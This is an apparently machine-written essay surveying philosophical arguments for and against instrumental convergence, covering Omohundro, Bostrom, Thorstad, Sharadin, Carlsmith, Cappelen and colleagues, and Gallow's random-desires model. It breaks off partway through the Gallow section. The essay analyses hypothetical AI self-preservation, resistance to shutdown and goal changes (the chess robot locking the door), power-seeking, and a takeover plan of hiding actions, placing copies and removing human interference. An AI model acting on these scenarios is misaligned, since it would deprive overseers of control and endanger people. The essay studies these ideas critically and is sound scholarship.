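# Instrumental convergence or divergence: would advanced AI systems share a narrow set of goals or scatter across accidental ones?

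## Ends, means and the two places where goals can diverge

Instrumental convergence is the idea that intelligent agents with very different aims will tend to pursue the same few means, such as staying in operation, gathering resources and gaining power. Philosophers and computer scientists developed it to think about machines that are far more capable than people and have aims nobody could be sure of in advance. If the idea is right, part of what such a machine would do is still predictable. Much of the case that advanced AI could permanently disempower humanity depends on this idea.

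A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something an agent pursues because it helps to achieve a final goal. Drivers on a motorway are heading for many different towns, but almost all of them will have to stop for fuel. Reaching a particular town is a driver's final goal, and getting fuel is an instrumental one. A petrol station owner can do good business without knowing where any of the drivers are going. The comparison comes from *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

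Agents can converge on an instrumental goal without valuing it for its own sake. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, illustrates this with air travel. Nearly everyone on a plane bought a ticket, but that doesn't mean they enjoy buying tickets or would buy one to a place they didn't want to visit. The convergence idea doesn't depend on built-in urges, although people do have some that resemble instrumental goals. Humans evolved curiosity, for instance, whereas a pure planner would work out case by case whether a piece of information was worth having.

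### What an agent could want

The argument starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Bostrom (2012) presents in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" is compatible in principle with "more or less any final goal". A highly intelligent machine could care only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating the decimals of pi or making paperclips. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

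Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. A being could be highly intelligent in this sense and still want to count sand, though many people's first reaction is that it would notice the goal is pointless. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man with ordinary concern for his future pains, except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man always prefers agony on a future Tuesday to the slightest pain on another day. Parfit thought this irrational, and perhaps it is, but the man could still be an excellent planner who schedules his painful operations for Tuesdays. Similarly, even if some moral truths move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp them.

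The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, and does not estimate which goals are likely. Bostrom notes that it does not imply engineers could easily give a superintelligent system any goal they liked. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow points out that even if intelligence is compatible with any desire, a system trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. He sets this question aside to study agents whose desires we know nothing about.

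### The same means for many ends

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in a conference volume in February 2008, the computer scientist Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to understand and improve themselves, make their goals explicit and guard them against change, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. His best-known illustration, a robot that only wants to play chess, is in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a March 2008 lecture. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Omohundro added that the argument applied whatever the goal was, and whether the robot ran on neural networks, a theorem prover or something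 else.

The argument assumes that an agent chooses the act with the highest *expected utility*. To calculate an act's expected utility, the agent gives each possible outcome a value, or *utility*, multiplies that value by the outcome's probability and adds up the results.

Suppose the chess robot counts each win as 1 and everything else as 0. It can win ten games today, but there is a 30 per cent chance that someone will unplug it at midday, after five wins. If it plays on, its expected utility is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5. It could instead give up one game to lock the door to the room with the socket, which would guarantee nine wins. That is more than 8.5, so the robot locks the door. If the chance of unplugging were only 10 per cent, playing on would be worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5, and the robot would not lock the door. Survival has value in these calculations only because it allows the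 robot to win more games.

The same calculation works for any final goal, because the utilities can be anything. As Tarsney (2025) stresses in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assuming that an agent maximises expected utility places substantial constraints on how it chooses means but none on the content of its final goals.

It is less clear whether real systems would choose in this way. Omohundro thought they eventually would. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, paying for each leg without ending up better off by its own standards, and others can exploit it. He argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would look for all such weaknesses and remove them until it became an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney is sceptical of such arguments. Bostrom also thinks they prove less than they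 seem to, since an agent that expects to meet no clever bookmaker, or that simply declines to bet, loses little by having somewhat incoherent beliefs and saves itself the effort of correcting them.

Omohundro later restated the case. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) extends the chess example to other drives. The robot would resist a programmer who wanted it to value draughts as well, because it would then play less chess, and it would want money for chess books and tutors. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument for self-protection to a single conditional about chess and being turned off, which Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew understood easily.

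Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and wording. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The version in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Gallow quotes, is almost the same, but has "a broad spectrum of situated intelligent agents" in place of "many". Bostrom moves from a claim about what would help an agent to a claim about what agents will do, and Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the two. Bostrom avoids the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. He points out that most adults file a tax return, but nobody would say that they have a drive to do it.

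His list has five entries:

- **Self-preservation.** An agent whose goal reaches into the future can usually do more for it by being there, even if it places no final value on its own survival.
- **Goal preservation.** An agent that keeps its present final goals is more likely to act on them later. Bostrom considers this more basic than survival for software, because a program that can copy itself has little reason to care about any one copy as long as something with its goals carries on.
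- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning and more information tend to produce better decisions.
- **Technology.** More efficient methods turn the same inputs into more of whatever the agent values.
- **Resources.** With mature technology, matter, energy, space and time could serve almost any purpose.

Bostrom notes exceptions to these instrumental goals. An agent might rewrite its own goals so that others who can inspect them will trust its promises, or drop part of a goal that takes too much space to store. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, also single out situations in which other agents respond to an agent's goals. More intelligence does not always justify the resources it uses. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain. An agent that arrives after its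 rivals have claimed everything may have nothing left to acquire.

Modest goals offer less protection than they seem to. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it still cannot be completely certain that there are 32, or that each one meets the specification. It could use more resources to count them again, then more to check that count, and it would continue as long as no other action had a higher expected utility.

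The original list of means has no separate entry for power. Later writers added it, defining it broadly as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Tarsney observes that many, if not all, of the other means can be seen as ways of getting or keeping power.

### A scatter in ends and a scatter in means

A natural objection is that anyone who predicts that faulty AI systems will all pursue the same short list of goals seems to be predicting that independent accidents will have the same result. Engineers do not write a goal down and install it in a modern AI system. They train the system and find out afterwards, imperfectly, what it has learned. Training can go wrong in many unrelated ways. One developer might reward the wrong measure, for example, while another leaves a gap in the training examples. We should therefore expect the resulting goals to vary, just as badly made compasses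 would point in different directions. Saying that an AI "will not have the goals we want" only rules goals out. An AI that counts grains of sand and one that makes paperclips both fit that description, yet their goals have nothing in common.

Proponents of convergence accept the first half of this. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their supplement that superintelligent systems built with current methods could end up with an enormous variety of final goals that researchers can hardly predict or shape. In *AI Goals Forecast*, Kokotajlo (2025) tries to classify the many goals that training might produce and explain why each is plausible. Bostrom looks at means because an agent's ends may be impossible to predict. He describes three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. If its designers are competent, one can ask what they wanted. If it is a copy of a human brain, it may have inherited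 human motives. If neither applies, one can ask which means would serve almost any goal. Only this third method still works when the engineers have made unknown mistakes.

On this view, agents converge on the same means because of the world they act in, regardless of the accidents that gave them their goals. Arbital's entry opens with a visitor to a distant planet who finds a vast structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. The visitor cannot tell what the builders were making, but can tell that somebody built it, because moving materials and energy efficiently is useful for making nearly anything. A diamond factory and a paperclip factory could use identical power lines, even though their products have almost nothing in common.

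Arbital's entry also puts the idea in symbols. Let *U*₁, *U*₂, *U*₃ and so on be possible final goals, written as utility functions. For each goal *U*ₖ, let *π*ₖ be the *policy*, or overall plan of action, with the highest expected utility. A category of policies *X*, such as all those in which the agent gathers more resources, is convergent if *π*ₖ falls inside *X* for most of the goals. As a rough test, the entry proposes 90 per cent of the workable utility functions that can be written as short computer programs, though it calls this threshold arbitrary. The claim concerns only where the best policies lie, so the goals themselves can differ without limit.

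Instrumental convergence is a claim about most goals, so single counterexamples do not refute it. An agent that wants to make paperclips without using superconductors, for example, will not build superconducting cables. The claim is also about broad categories. "Acquire resources" is a much better candidate for a convergent goal than "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes", since a capable agent may well find a better tool. Bostrom similarly warns that we could foresee that a superintelligent agent would pursue resources and still have no idea how. Two agents that get rich have converged in this sense even if one trades and the other steals, although the effects on others differ.

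Agents can therefore diverge in their final goals, in the means they adopt, or in both, and the spread in one does not determine the spread in the other. Agents with the same final goal could take opposite courses if one had no rivals and the other had many. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with widely different final goals would adopt similar means. Evidence that faults in training scatter an AI's final goals therefore counts against the thesis only if those different goals also lead to different means. In Gallow's example of how this could happen, an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to stop to improve its mind or hoard resources, because the milk would arrive later.

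Both kinds of spread require agents that have final goals and keep them. A faulty system might instead have no stable goals. *Against Instrumental Convergence*, an online essay, makes a similar claim, that most possible minds are not goal-directed in the required sense. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) similarly observes that language models appear to express different values in different contexts.

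## What follows if an AI does not have the goals we want

The claim that a superintelligent AI will not have the goals we want only rules out some goals. To predict what the AI would do, we would also need to know how likely each remaining goal is.

Suppose an AI could end up with any one of 1,000 final goals, and people would be happy with 10 of them. Seizing power from humans would be the AI's best course of action under 495 of the other 990. Suppose also, as a pessimist would, that the AI is certain to miss the 10 good goals. The probability could still be spread over the other 990 in many ways. The 495 power-favouring goals might have a combined probability of only 5 per cent if training mostly produces small, short-lived goals, or 95 per cent if it mostly produces goals that can always absorb more resources. In both cases, it is equally true that the AI will not have the goals we want.

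If all 990 goals were equally likely, the chance of a harmful one would be 50 per cent, but that figure depends on how finely the list divides the goals. If we replace each of the 495 harmless goals with ten slightly different versions and again treat every goal as equally likely, the chance falls to 495 out of 5,445, or about 9 per cent.

The variety of an AI's likely goals also does not determine how dangerous they are. If an AI has a 95 per cent chance of having a goal that favours seizing power, nearly all of that probability could be concentrated on one goal, such as making paperclips, or spread across hundreds. Nobody could guess the AI's goal in the second case, but the AI would be just as likely to favour seizing power. Varied, accidental goals can therefore still be dangerous, but not merely because nobody wanted them.

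### From useful to pursued to catastrophic

To say that a goal "favours seizing power" is to run several ideas together. Thorstad distinguishes three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- The *usefulness claim* is that certain things would raise the chances of achieving an agent's final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- The *pursuit claim* is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
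- The *catastrophic pursuit claim* is that they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad quotes several recent papers that define instrumental convergence as the usefulness claim alone. That claim is easy to defend, and Gallow points out that some definitions make it trivial. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively with no downside, then power is useful by definition. Free birthday candles and the ability to dance the Macarena, if it had no downside, would be useful in the same sense, but nobody expects superintelligent machines to pursue either. If "power" means having more options, the claim has some content but is not always true, because a longer menu takes longer to read and having more options than other people may cause resentment.

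Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. He would find it useful to be a billionaire, but he is not at all likely to try, because he values the money less than the time it would take to get it and he might well fail. He also warns that the common claim that a superintelligent AI "will be incentivised" to gain resources is ambiguous. It could mean that having resources would help the AI, or that pursuing them would be its rational choice. People tend to argue for the first and then predict behaviour as if they had established the second.

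Some people have replied to Gallow that a superintelligent agent could get resources and technology with such small drawbacks that it would accept them. He answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so assuming the drawbacks are small means assuming something about its desires. This seems only partly right. Whether lying is a drawback depends on what the agent happens to dislike. But when a chess robot gives up a game to lock the door, the drawback is the lost game, and a faster robot that can lock the door between games loses nothing. More capable agents waste less time and fail less often, so gaining power has smaller drawbacks for any agent that doesn't mind the methods.

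Agents usually have several goals and will not always sacrifice the rest for one of them, so they may reject some methods of getting what they want. Money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Even agents who do pursue money and power mostly stop well short of catastrophe. Thorstad, like most people, wants his monthly pay, but far fewer people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control over humanity. He thinks this is partly because they would fail, but also because most people find world domination unappealing.

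These examples all involve people, who have scruples that pessimists expect an AI to lack. The examples show that each step can fail, but not that it would fail for an AI. To find out whether it would, we would need to know what the AI would have to give up to gain power and what else it cared about.

### What it takes to promote a goal

Even the usefulness claim is hard to make precise. Bostrom writes of things that would "increase the chances" of an agent's goal being realised. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin accepts the common view that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if, and only if, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, opening an umbrella promotes the goal of staying dry, unless the umbrella is full of holes. But if promoting a goal means making it more likely, the increase has to be measured against a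 baseline, and Sharadin argues that the obvious baselines all fail.

One candidate baseline is the chance of success if the agent does nothing. Suppose Artie has applied for a job and will get it as long as he does nothing more. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, but it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Another candidate is the chance of success if the agent doesn't perform the act. Suppose Artie can secure the job by writing to the head of department, but would otherwise write to the dean, which would also work. Writing to the head then makes success no more likely, so it wouldn't count as promoting his goal, even though it guarantees him the job.

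The third candidate is the chance of success just before the act. Artie now has the job and wants tenure. He has an 88 per cent chance of publishing regularly, which would give him a 95 per cent chance of tenure. He has a 10 per cent chance of publishing sporadically, which would give him a 75 per cent chance of tenure, and a 2 per cent chance of publishing nothing, which would give him a 0.1 per cent chance of tenure. His overall chance is 0.88 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.02 × 0.001, or about 91 per cent. Publishing sporadically would lower this to 75 per cent, so it would count as working against tenure, although it is far better than not publishing at all.

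Sharadin's solution is that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some other act. Publishing sporadically promotes Artie's goal compared with never publishing, but not compared with publishing regularly. Applied to Bostrom's argument, this means that acquiring extreme resources *rather than none* would help with almost any goal, but is alarming only if those are the AI's only options. Sharadin compares this to a man called Brett, who has more reason to cook and eat people than to cook and eat poison, but is a threat only if he has nothing else to eat. Acquiring extreme resources *rather than moderate ones* would be alarming in many more situations, but it doesn't help with every goal. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum now can do it as easily with one dollar as with a million, and someone who wants to be middle class should avoid the million.

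The gum buyer wants gum "right now", so it has no time to use extra resources to become more certain of success. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips also has a small goal, but it has time to use extra resources to become more certain of its count. Moderate resources are therefore as good as extreme ones only if the goal is small and the agent has no use for further certainty, for example because it has a deadline or is satisfied once success is likely enough.

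Other goals are open-ended, such as calculating the decimals of pi, where more computing power would always yield more digits. Sharadin replies that nobody has shown that such goals make up a large share of those a superintelligent agent might have. Even an agent with such a goal might do better to aim for moderate resources. Having extreme resources may be better, but trying to get them is harder and can go wrong in worse ways. Sharadin, for example, would be happy to have many millions of dollars but would rather not pursue them.

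Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match it more closely. If an agent's goal is to count all the sand on a beach, a world in which it has counted 99 per cent matches that goal better than one in which it has counted half. Extra resources don't improve the match unless the goal is about resources, so the convergence argument fails at once on this account. But filling a car's tank doesn't make the world match the goal of being in a particular town more closely either, and it is still a good way to get there. As Sharadin notes, supporters of this account usually combine it with one based on probability, which brings back the question of what the comparison is.

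### The argument from misalignment

The inference from unwanted goals to catastrophe is most explicit in arguments about *misaligned* AI, meaning AI with goals that its designers did not intend or that people would not want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave one of the best-known versions in a 2021 report and restated it in 2025. As Thorstad presents it, Carlsmith argues that by 2070:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are powerful and agentic in the relevant ways.
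2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build aligned systems of this kind than misaligned ones that are still superficially attractive to deploy.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This problem will grow until humanity is fully disempowered.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each step conditional on the ones before it, while Thorstad treats them as separate claims. Instrumental convergence supports two of these claims. Alignment is supposed to be hard because it is difficult to find useful goals that power would not help achieve. Misaligned systems are supposed to seek power because it helps agents achieve many different goals.

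Thorstad finds a shorter argument inside this one and calls it the *argument from misalignment*. Its first premise is that humanity will soon develop and deploy a wide range of misaligned agents. Its second is that there are things misaligned agents would probably pursue far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The conclusion is the catastrophic pursuit claim.

The argument depends on how badly misaligned the agents have to be. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, because people don't want it to have that goal. It would not be surprising if every AI were misaligned to that degree, but there is no reason to think this would lead an AI to overthrow humanity. The second premise needs a much more serious fault, and Thorstad describes two that would be enough. One is *catastrophic underweighting*, in which an agent considers human disempowerment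 far less bad than it should. The other is *rapid swamping*, in which an agent values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success would outweigh the disempowerment of humanity.

Suppose that an agent should value human disempowerment at minus one million. An agent that underweights disempowerment might value it at minus 10, and would then accept it in return for anything worth 11. An agent whose concern about disempowerment is swamped by another goal might value it at the full minus one million but also value every paperclip at 1. If that agent could make a billion paperclips by taking over, it would do so, even though it cared about disempowerment as much as it should.

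The argument looks strong only if "misaligned" means different things in its two premises. If the word covers the green-tea case, the premise about deployment is very plausible, but the premise about disempowerment is not. If it covers only underweighting and swamping, the premise about disempowerment becomes plausible, but somebody has to show that people will deploy agents with faults that severe.

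Defenders of the deployment premise point to reward misspecification, goal misgeneralisation and the difficulty of detecting them. Thorstad accepts that some of these faults will occur and escape notice, but says that no known example is close to being as severe as the argument needs. He also thinks language models understand people's wishes too well to make the crude mistakes in the standard stories. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o what it would do if it were superintelligent and its only goal were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies, and when he asked if it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the request, but weaker evidence about what a superintelligent agent would want, because an agent could know exactly what its designers meant and not care.

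Thorstad also attacks a stronger claim than Carlsmith needs. The catastrophic pursuit claim is about a *wide range* of agents, whereas Carlsmith's fourth step requires only that *some* misaligned systems seek power. Suppose that only one misaligned system in twenty had a severe enough fault. The catastrophic pursuit claim would then be false, at least for misaligned systems. But if 100 of these systems acquired their goals independently, the chance that at least one was dangerous would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Real systems are not independent, since copies of one model are likely to share its goals. And one dangerous system among 100 might not get very far. Relying on a few bad systems therefore makes Carlsmith's fourth step easier to defend but his fifth step harder.

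### Unwanted ends as a separate premise

Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that they never inferred convergence from misalignment. In Gallow's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument, the orthogonality thesis implies that a superintelligent AI is unlikely to have desires like ours, while instrumental convergence implies that it is likely to be a threat whatever its desires are. Yudkowsky and Soares argue similarly in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*. They imagine an AI with many strange preferences, perhaps millions, and they think that keeping people alive, happy and free would not be the best way to satisfy any of them. The AI has no wish to harm anyone, but many dangerous strategies would help it, and it doesn't care about the people in the way. Applied to Thorstad's example, convergence explains why the AI would want the money, and its unwanted goals explain why it has no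 scruples about robbing the bank.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, a wider spread of goals does not support the sceptic's case. Suppose that, in the earlier example, seizing power were the best course for nearly all of the 990 unwanted goals rather than half of them. Almost any way of dividing the probability among them would then give a high chance of danger, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that the bad outcome is "relatively insensitive" to what the AI is aiming at. A very even spread would strengthen their case, because it would leave only a 1 per cent chance of landing on one of the 10 goals people want.

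They also respond to Sharadin's point that moderate resources may be enough. An AI with open-ended preferences would rather not share the universe with other superintelligences, and humans might build one at any time, so it might have to act early even if that is risky. An agent that settles for a moderate share could later lose it to a rival. On this view, the AI would hide what it was doing, place copies of itself where nobody would look, build its own supply chains and then remove people's ability to interfere or to create competitors.

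That reasoning applies to agents with at least one preference that can never be fully satisfied. Yudkowsky and Soares can say that an AI with thousands of strange preferences would very likely have such a preference. But the same variety makes it more likely that some of the AI's preferences favour leaving people alone, as Thorstad's own scruples do. Yudkowsky and Soares rule this out by saying that none of the strange preferences would be *best* fulfilled by flourishing humans. An AI that wanted conversation, for instance, might find that it could build better conversational partners than people. This may be true of most preferences, but it is a claim about what the AI's goals would be, and it does not follow from the statement that nobody wanted those goals.

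### Conflict and destruction

Philosophers recently debated how much convergence adds once the goals of humans and AI conflict. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. They describe four ways people might survive. Technical barriers could stop AI from becoming that powerful, or humanity could ban the research. Failing that, powerful AI systems could have goals that keep them from destroying us, or people could reliably detect and disable those whose goals would lead them to do so.

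Cappelen and colleagues point out that an AI's goals would let humanity survive if they didn't include destroying it, even as a means to something else. The AI wouldn't have to be a moral saint. They call the lack of such a goal "AI indifference", whereas Yudkowsky and Soares use "indifference" for the attitude they fear. An AI that cared only about mathematics would be indifferent in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense, but if it would destroy humanity to make room for more computers, it would not be indifferent in Cappelen and colleagues' sense.

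Cappelen and colleagues don't think AI systems will get their goals at random, because developers want to sell AI workers to companies, and a good worker has to promote its company's success. One company's gain is often another's loss, so AI systems could end up in serious conflict with some people because they have exactly the goals that other people wanted them to have. Cappelen and colleagues also give instrumental reasons for conflict: most goals need scarce resources, an AI may resist human control whatever its goals, and controlling the Earth would help it achieve almost any goal.

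Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, replies that conflict does not entail destruction. Nation states also pursue long-term goals that favour some people over others, and they often come into conflict, but this alone is not a strong reason to expect them to destroy humanity. Anyone who predicted this would have to explain how it would happen, perhaps by describing the available weapons and the psychology of the people in charge of them. He considers the instrumental convergence thesis "ultimately very weak" because it does not specify how much power an agent would seek or what it would give up to get it. A father needs some money and influence to look after his children, but more power is not always in his interest. More capable agents may need more resources, as Cappelen and colleagues suggest, but they may also have more complicated goals, such as avoiding violence or deferring to people.

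Svarc thinks his opponents need a claim he calls Instrumental Power Risk: for a wide range of plausible goals, pursuing power is an AI's best chance of achieving everything it wants on balance, even if this brings destruction to humanity. He finds no defence of this claim in their paper.

Cappelen and colleagues answered him in December 2025, in the same journal. They say they meant only to give reasons for thinking alignment is less likely to succeed, not to prove that it will fail. They accept that researchers are still investigating how strong convergence arguments are, and that an AI might want power but not enough to seek human extinction. But they doubt the comparison with nations, because states keep the peace partly through their ability to hurt each other, and humans may be unable to deter a vastly more powerful AI. They are also considering a period of thousands of years, over which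 they think nation states might well cause an extinction-level catastrophe too.

To strengthen the convergence argument, Cappelen and colleagues add an assumption about how people will treat AI systems. If developers constantly destroy and replace them, take the products of their labour and frustrate most of their goals, a desire for survival or power is more likely to end in catastrophe. They suggest estimating three probabilities: that the AI will seek power and self-preservation, that humanity will treat it very badly, and that a catastrophe will follow if both happen. Illustrative values of 80, 50 and 10 per cent give 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1, or 4 per cent. They say that, for their purposes, this reasoning only needs to lower the probability of alignment by a few percentage points.

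This claim is much easier to defend than Bostrom's suggestion that catastrophe is the "default outcome", but it is also much smaller. It depends partly on how people choose to treat the systems they build, not just on the AI's goals.

### When weak convergence is enough

In a later essay, Carlsmith writes that he left instrumental convergence "too amorphous" in some of his earlier work. He argues that an AI with some incentive to seek power would not necessarily "go rogue" (seek power in ways its developers did not intend), and he describes three groups of conditions that have to hold first.

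The first group of conditions concerns agency. The AI has to make plans, act on them, stick to them and consider a plan that involves going rogue. The second concerns motivation. The AI has to care about the results of its actions over a period long enough to get power and use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. Carlsmith expects developers to build systems that roughly meet these conditions, because companies want AI that can complete long projects and run businesses. He is much less sure about the third group, which concerns incentives. Going rogue has to be better, by the AI's own standards, than the best alternative.

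Carlsmith breaks this choice down into the probability of success and four other factors. *Ambition* is how much the AI values the power it would gain. *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get there. *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing, and *satisfaction* is how good its best alternative is. If *p* is the probability of success and the other letters are initials, a simple way to put this together is that the AI goes rogue when

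*p*(*A* − *I*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*.

His example is an employee who could steal $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She would have to lie and live abroad under a false name, and she thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Suppose she values the money at 100 and the wrongdoing at minus 30, so that success is worth 70, and she values failure at minus 60 and her present life at 20. The expected value of stealing is then 0.5 × 70 − 0.5 × 60 = 5, which is less than 20, so she stays honest. If she were 99 per cent sure of success, it would be 0.99 × 70 − 0.01 × 60 = 68.7, and she would steal. Only her chance of success differs between the two cases, since her values and the usefulness of $10 million stay the same.

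Carlsmith uses this framework to explain why earlier writers needed only a weak form of convergence. They were mostly thinking of an AI that could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. Such an AI is very unlikely to fail, so *p* is close to 1 and *F* hardly matters. It can also choose a method it doesn't object to, so *I* is close to zero. The condition then reduces to *A* > *S*, which means the AI only has to value having taken over slightly more than its best alternative. Gallow's reasons for not trying to become a billionaire are that it would take too long and probably fail, and neither would apply to this AI.

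An AI that can choose its methods may find an honest way to take over if it objects to lying, but it can't avoid taking control of the future from people, because every successful takeover does that. In the formula, an objection to that outcome lowers *A*, the value of the power itself, even when success is certain. An easy takeover therefore removes most of the practical obstacles to catastrophe, but it doesn't answer Thorstad's question about how much weight the AI gives to human disempowerment.

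It is also unclear whether a takeover would be easy. Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI could take over easily if progress were very fast, but he doesn't think it's obvious. Many slightly weaker AIs would already exist, some of them working on security at the same company, and rival developers might be close behind. But people who rely on some AI systems to restrain others are in danger if the systems cooperate against them, or if each one goes rogue separately.

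Defenders of convergence can therefore set aside the objection that unwanted goals might be scattered, but they still have to show that their argument holds for the goals AI systems are likely to have. A result about all conceivable goals is of little use if training mostly produces modest and short-lived ones. They also have to show that the likely goals make a takeover better for the AI than its best alternative, after allowing for the risk of failure and any value it places on people remaining in control. If a takeover would be difficult, the AI needs correspondingly strong reasons to attempt one. Tarsney thinks there is at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but that the claim might be of limited use for prediction because an agent's options cannot always be ranked.

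## What an agent with random goals would do

Gallow treats a superintelligent agent's desires as a random sample of all possible desires and asks which acts a rational agent with such desires would choose. This is the case in which final goals vary most widely. If certain means were still more likely to be chosen, part of an AI's behaviour would remain predictable however widely accidents in training scattered its goals.

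An act passes Gallow's test for convergence if the agent has a better than 1 in *n* chance of choosing it from a menu of *n* acts. The test is easy to pass, since an act on a menu of ten would need only an 11 per cent chance, and the agent would still probably do something else. Gallow concludes that most of the means on Bostrom's list fail even this test.

### Drawing desires at random

The model starts with *worlds*. A world is one complete way that things could turn out, and Gallow assumes that there are finitely many of them. An agent's desires are a function *D* that gives each world *W* a number, *D*(*W*), which is higher the better that world satisfies the agent. The function also covers worlds in which the agent dies early or never exists, so an agent can want those too. Each act makes some worlds more likely than others, and the act's expected utility is

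*p*₁*D*(*W*₁) + *p*₂*D*(*W*₂) + *p*₃*D*(*W*₃) + …

where *p*₁ is the probability of *W*₁ if the agent performs the act, and so on.

Gallow counts desires as randomly sampled if our uncertainty about them meets three conditions:

- **Equal means.** We expect every world to satisfy the agent to the same degree, *μ*.
- **Symmetry.** A world is as likely to beat *μ* by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
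- **Independence.** Learning how much the agent likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much it likes the others.

A computer that picked a number between 0 and 10 for each world separately, with every number equally likely, would meet all three conditions, and *μ* would be 5.

The results also depend on how much detail a world contains. In a *small-world* decision, two acts could lead to the same world, because the description of the world leaves out which act the agent chose. In a *grand-world* decision, the description includes the choice, so no two acts can lead to the same world.

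Suppose an agent can bring about any world it likes for certain, or perform one further act that might lead to any of them. If the worlds are small, the uncertain act can never be better than all the others, because its expected utility is an average of the worlds' utilities and can't exceed the highest of them. If the worlds are grand, the uncertain act could be the best, because the agent might enjoy not knowing what will happen.

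Gallow thinks the model should use grand worlds because real agents face grand-world decisions. An agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to turn humanity into computers, and a model shouldn't rule out that preference in advance.

### Choosing once

Random desires could favour anything. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour one and infinitely many favour the other. In a grand-world decision, for any given act, infinitely many desires make it better than every alternative. These facts do not count against the convergence thesis, because it is about what agents are likely to do.

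Gallow's first result about likelihood is that an agent with randomly sampled desires is exactly as likely to prefer act *A* to act *B* as to prefer *B* to *A*. He proves this with probability theory, but a simpler argument also works. Any set of desires can be reflected around the average, so that if the average is 5, a world worth 7 becomes worth 3 and a world worth 1 becomes worth 9. The reflected desires are just as likely as the originals, because each number is sampled independently and symmetrically around the average. Reflection also reverses every preference, so if *A* had an expected utility of 6 and *B* had 4.5, *A* now has 4 and *B* has 5.5. Every agent that prefers *A* therefore has an equally likely counterpart that prefers *B*.

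This holds however the acts differ, even if *A* is "acquire a vast fortune" and *B* is "sit still". It also means that no act on any menu has more than a 50 per cent chance of being the best, because it would have to beat every rival and has only an even chance of beating each one.

With three or more acts, however, some can be more likely than others to come out on top. Suppose that the value of every world comes from the same normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of *σ*. The expected utility of an act is then also uncertain, with a standard deviation of

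*σ* × √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …).

Gallow calls the square root the *magnitude* of the act's probability distribution. If an act leads to one world for certain, its magnitude is 1. With two equally likely worlds, it is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and with four it is 0.5. When the magnitude is lower, the act's expected utility tends to stay closer to the average, because good and bad worlds partly cancel out. An agent may love or hate a single world, but it is unlikely to love all four worlds that an act might produce.

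Acts with very uncertain consequences are therefore rarely the best or the worst option. Of the three acts just described, the certain one has about a 38 per cent chance of being best, the one with two possible results about 33 per cent, and the one with four about 29 per cent. Gallow gives the same percentages for his own illustration, three bell curves of different widths. He concludes that a random agent leans towards acts that leave less to chance.

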